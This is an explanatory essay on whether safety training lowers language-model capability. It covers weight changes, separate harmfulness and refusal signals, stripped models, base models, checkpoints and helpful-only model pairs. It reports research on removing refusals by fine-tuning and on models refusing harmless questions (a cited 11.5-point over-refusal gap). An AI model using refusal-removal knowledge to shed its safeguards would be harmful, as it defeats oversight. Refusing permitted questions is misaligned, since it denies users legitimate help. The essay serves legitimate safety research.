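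The mechanism probably explains this. Suppose the shift in x lowers x · k from 3 to 1. Tripling k brings the product back to 3, so the component is as active as before. But x is still shifted, and so is everything else in the model that depends on it.

The higher perplexity may not be a loss of ability, though. F1 didn't fall, and the preferred examples in the training data were GPT-2's own most probable continuations, which could have made its predictions narrower. Anthropic's researchers also found that preference training made their models worse at predicting text, which they attributed to training for a different goal. Although the experiment concerned toxic language in a very small model, not refusals in a modern one, it shows that R can be close to zero even when the unwanted behavior returns completely.

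### What safety training changes

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied safety training more directly. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with something to perform it on. Whether an input is safe depends on the combination, just as designing a bicycle and giving the history of bombs are both acceptable but designing a bomb isn't. They then used safety fine-tuning to teach the models to produce a special "null" output for unsafe inputs and to perform the task as usual for safe ones.

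Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights before safety fine-tuning from the weights afterwards and measured how strongly the change, ΔW, acted on different inputs. It acted mainly on the unsafe ones. For a safe input with activation a, the effect ΔW · a was close to zero, so

(W + ΔW) · a ≈ W · a

and that layer processed the input almost as it had before.

They also added ΔW gradually, from none of it to all of it. The more they added, the more clearly the models separated unsafe inputs from safe ones, while behavior on safe inputs stayed essentially the same. Adding more than the full amount made the model trained with the weakest of the three methods more resistant to adversarial prompts, again without hurting performance on safe inputs.

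Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but for these they compared Meta's base models with its chat models. The difference reflects all of Meta's post-training, so it can't be attributed to safety training alone.

Other experiments suggest that recognizing a harmful request and refusing it are separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the activations of Llama and Qwen models at two points in the input. At the last token of the user's request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. At the end of the input, after the chat template's closing markers, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

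Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two signals did different things by adding each one to harmless requests and asking the model whether the request could cause harm. The harmfulness signal changed the model's answer to yes. With the refusal signal, the model generally still answered no, although the same signal made it refuse when given only the request. Arditi and colleagues had cautioned that their refusal direction might really represent harm. *HARC* (2026) explains that this direction came from the end of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal.

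Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal judgment of harm. A stripped model may therefore still classify a chemistry or computer security question as dangerous while answering it. If this makes its answers vaguer, removing refusals won't restore the lost quality. However, a model without safety training might have some of the same caution, since base models already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

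### Whether a shallow change means a small tax

The same findings also support a more reassuring argument. If safety training leaves most of a model's internal mechanisms intact and hardly affects how it processes harmless inputs, it probably doesn't reduce capability much. Stripped models would then show no recovery because safety training had removed little or no capability.

Some before-and-after comparisons fit this view. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) applied two forms of preference training for safety to several small models. Llama 2 7B scored 46.90% on MMLU before this training and 46.88% and 46.89% afterwards, a difference of two or three questions out of about 14,000. Mistral 7B fell from 62.0% to between 61.6% and 61.9%. These figures directly measure the capability lost to the added training. Leaving the safety data out of Tülu 3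 made no clear difference either.

But there is a gap between "the change is small" and "the loss is small". GPT-2's weights barely moved in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and its perplexity still rose by almost 8%. Small changes matter more when a task has many steps. Suppose safety training gives each step of a 100-step solution an additional 1-in-1,000 chance of going wrong. The model then completes only

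0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905

or about 90% of the solutions it would otherwise have completed. Jain and colleagues measured the effect of ΔW where the model chooses its first output token, so they would not have seen errors that build up over a long answer.

They also found that safety fine-tuning made the models' outputs less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones. The second effect doesn't fit the reassuring argument so well. Greater sensitivity isn't the same as lower accuracy, but it means the training affected how the models handled safe inputs.

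How much safety training changes a model depends mostly on the training data. Jain and colleagues kept training their models on safe tasks during safety fine-tuning, which partly explains why the models' responses to safe inputs barely changed. The DirectRefusal dataset included no safe tasks, and s1.1-32B lost 31 points after training on it, although other models lost little when Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained them on it with LoRA. A model can evidently learn to refuse through only a shallow change, but a particular developer's training may have changed more than that.

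A small loss of capability is therefore plausible when a recipe mixes safety examples with plenty of ordinary ones. The best evidence for this comes from the leave-out experiments. The ease of removing a model's refusals is weak evidence, because they might be just as easy to remove from s1.1-32B.

### Base models as a baseline

Developers of open-weight models often publish the base model as well. Let M be everything that the rest of post-training adds to a score. Then

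C(base) − C(official) = T − M

If M is 20 points and T is 1, the base model scores 19 points below the official one, so safety training appears to have raised the score substantially. This could explain most of the "alignment bonus" in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The paper's benchmark results compare base models with models trained to be both helpful and harmless, so they can't isolate the effect of the harmlessness training.

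The way testers prompt a base model can determine whether preference training appears to help or hurt performance. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter coding model did slightly better on HumanEval after preference training. But when the researchers prompted the base version with a few example conversations, some of them about code, it did slightly better than the trained one.

Tests designed for base models can also work poorly on chat models. When Anthropic's researchers asked for completions of sentences such as "The CEO was a", their trained models were more than ten times less likely than the base models to use a gendered word. They concluded that a measure of gender bias based on such rare answers would be mostly noise, so they rewrote the test.

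A base model may also have had safety training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) adds safety measures during pretraining and finds that models exposed to them earlier comply with more harmless requests. Comparing an official model with a base model made this way would miss any capability lost to the early safety training.

Base models are more useful starting points for experiments. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) focuses on them because developers don't disclose how they trained their official models, and those models vary widely. The official Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Such a model has few refusals to remove, so finding no capability gain after stripping it would be almost no evidence about models with heavier safety training.

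### Checkpoints from the middle of training

Some open developers also release checkpoints, the versions of a model saved between stages of post-training. A checkpoint shares more of the official model's training than the base model does, so less of M confounds a comparison between the checkpoint and the official model.

The ideal checkpoint would come just before a separate safety stage, but most recipes have no checkpoint that falls cleanly before safety training. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 learned to refuse most plainly harmful requests during instruction tuning. Yet *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which asked 26 models questions about culture in 16 countries, found that checkpoints from this stage barely refused its questions. In both model families, the gap between refusals of sensitive and harmless questions grew through preference training and the reinforcement learning that followed. A checkpoint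 taken after instruction tuning can therefore have learned to refuse plainly harmful requests but not yet sensitive questions.

*The Alignment Veto* uses "safety tax" to mean unwanted refusals rather than lost ability. Its instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones, a tax of 11.5 points. In some cases a model refused even though the probabilities it gave to the possible answers matched data from people, so the knowledge was still there.

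Researchers can learn more from a checkpoint by continuing its training twice, once with the developer's full data and once without the safety examples. The two resulting models would differ only in the later safety training and in ordinary variation between runs. This takes less compute than repeating all of post-training, but it requires the developer's data, and any refusals learned before the checkpoint would be in both models.

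OpenAI has run a similarly controlled experiment on the style of safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two versions of a model resembling o4-mini. They had the same architecture, pretraining and amount of safety training, but one learned to refuse and the other learned to give as much help as it safely could. If both took the same capability benchmark, the difference would be

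C(safe completions) − C(refusals) = T(refusals) − T(safe completions)

This would show which style lowers capability more, but not how much either lowers it. The difference is 2 points whether the drops are 1 and 3 points or 11 and 13. A third version without safety training would provide the baseline for measuring each drop.

### Helpful-only models

Developers already train models that come close to that third version. According to the forum post *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a helpful-only model complies with all requests, regardless of ethics or harm. Researchers use such models to test for dangerous capabilities in areas like biology and computer security, where a safety-trained model would often refuse.

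How a developer makes the model determines what it can show about the tax. OpenAI describes one way in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, it filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the post-training data, and afterwards rewarded the model for answering every request. The filtering leaves the safety training out from the beginning, which is what the definition of T requires. The reward stage is extra training that the counterfactual model wouldn't have had, so

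C(helpful-only) − C(official) = T + G

where G is the effect of that stage. Testing the model just before the reward stage would remove G. Filtering could still delete useful answers along with refusals, as Hartford's did.

OpenAI fine-tuned both versions in the pair on incorrect answers to see whether they would become misaligned in unrelated conversations. Safety training made no meaningful difference. The experiment shows how a matched pair can be used to isolate the effect of safety training, but a result about misalignment can't be used to estimate the effect on mathematics scores.

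Anthropic's documentation is less clear about how it makes the helpful-only versions of its Claude models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as models with safeguards and other harmlessness training removed. If "removed" means that Anthropic left the training out, they are close to counterfactual models. If it means that Anthropic trained an existing safe model to stop refusing, they are stripped models made by the developer, and they could have kept part of the tax. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the effects of safety training may survive later training for helpfulness, so the second possibility is worth taking seriously.

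The tests that developers most need helpful-only models for are poor measures of the tax. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version was well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign by itself, while the fully trained version refused. Because a refusal gives no capability score, the two versions' capabilities can't be compared on that test. Measuring the tax requires tests that both versions will answer, such as MMLU or GSM8K, run the same way on each.

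In 2022, Anthropic trained a suitable pair of assistants, one on preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness and the other on the helpfulness preferences alone. About 44,000 of the 162,000 preference comparisons were about harmlessness. But the published comparison of the two assistants uses human judgments, while the benchmark scores compare the assistant trained on both kinds of preferences with base models.

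In one test, crowdworkers compared the assistants' answers with answers by professional writers. They preferred the helpful and harmless assistant to the writers 56% of the time and the helpful-only one 51% of the time. Treating the preferences as odds gives

(0.56 / 0.44) / (0.51 / 0.49) = 1.22

which means that the helpful and harmless assistant would win about 55% of direct comparisons. That is the opposite of a tax, but it is weak evidence. The result was somewhat inconsistent with Anthropic's other rankings of the two assistants, probably because the writers' prompts were unusual, and the researchers thought many of those prompts were too easy. Crowdworkers judging which answer they prefer may also miss a subtle mistake that a benchmark would catch.

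A developer with a matched pair could also find out how misleading stripped models are by removing the refusals from the official version and testing all three models on the same questions. The model without safety training would give T and the stripped one would give D. Repeating this for several recipes would show whether T and D ever rise and fall together.
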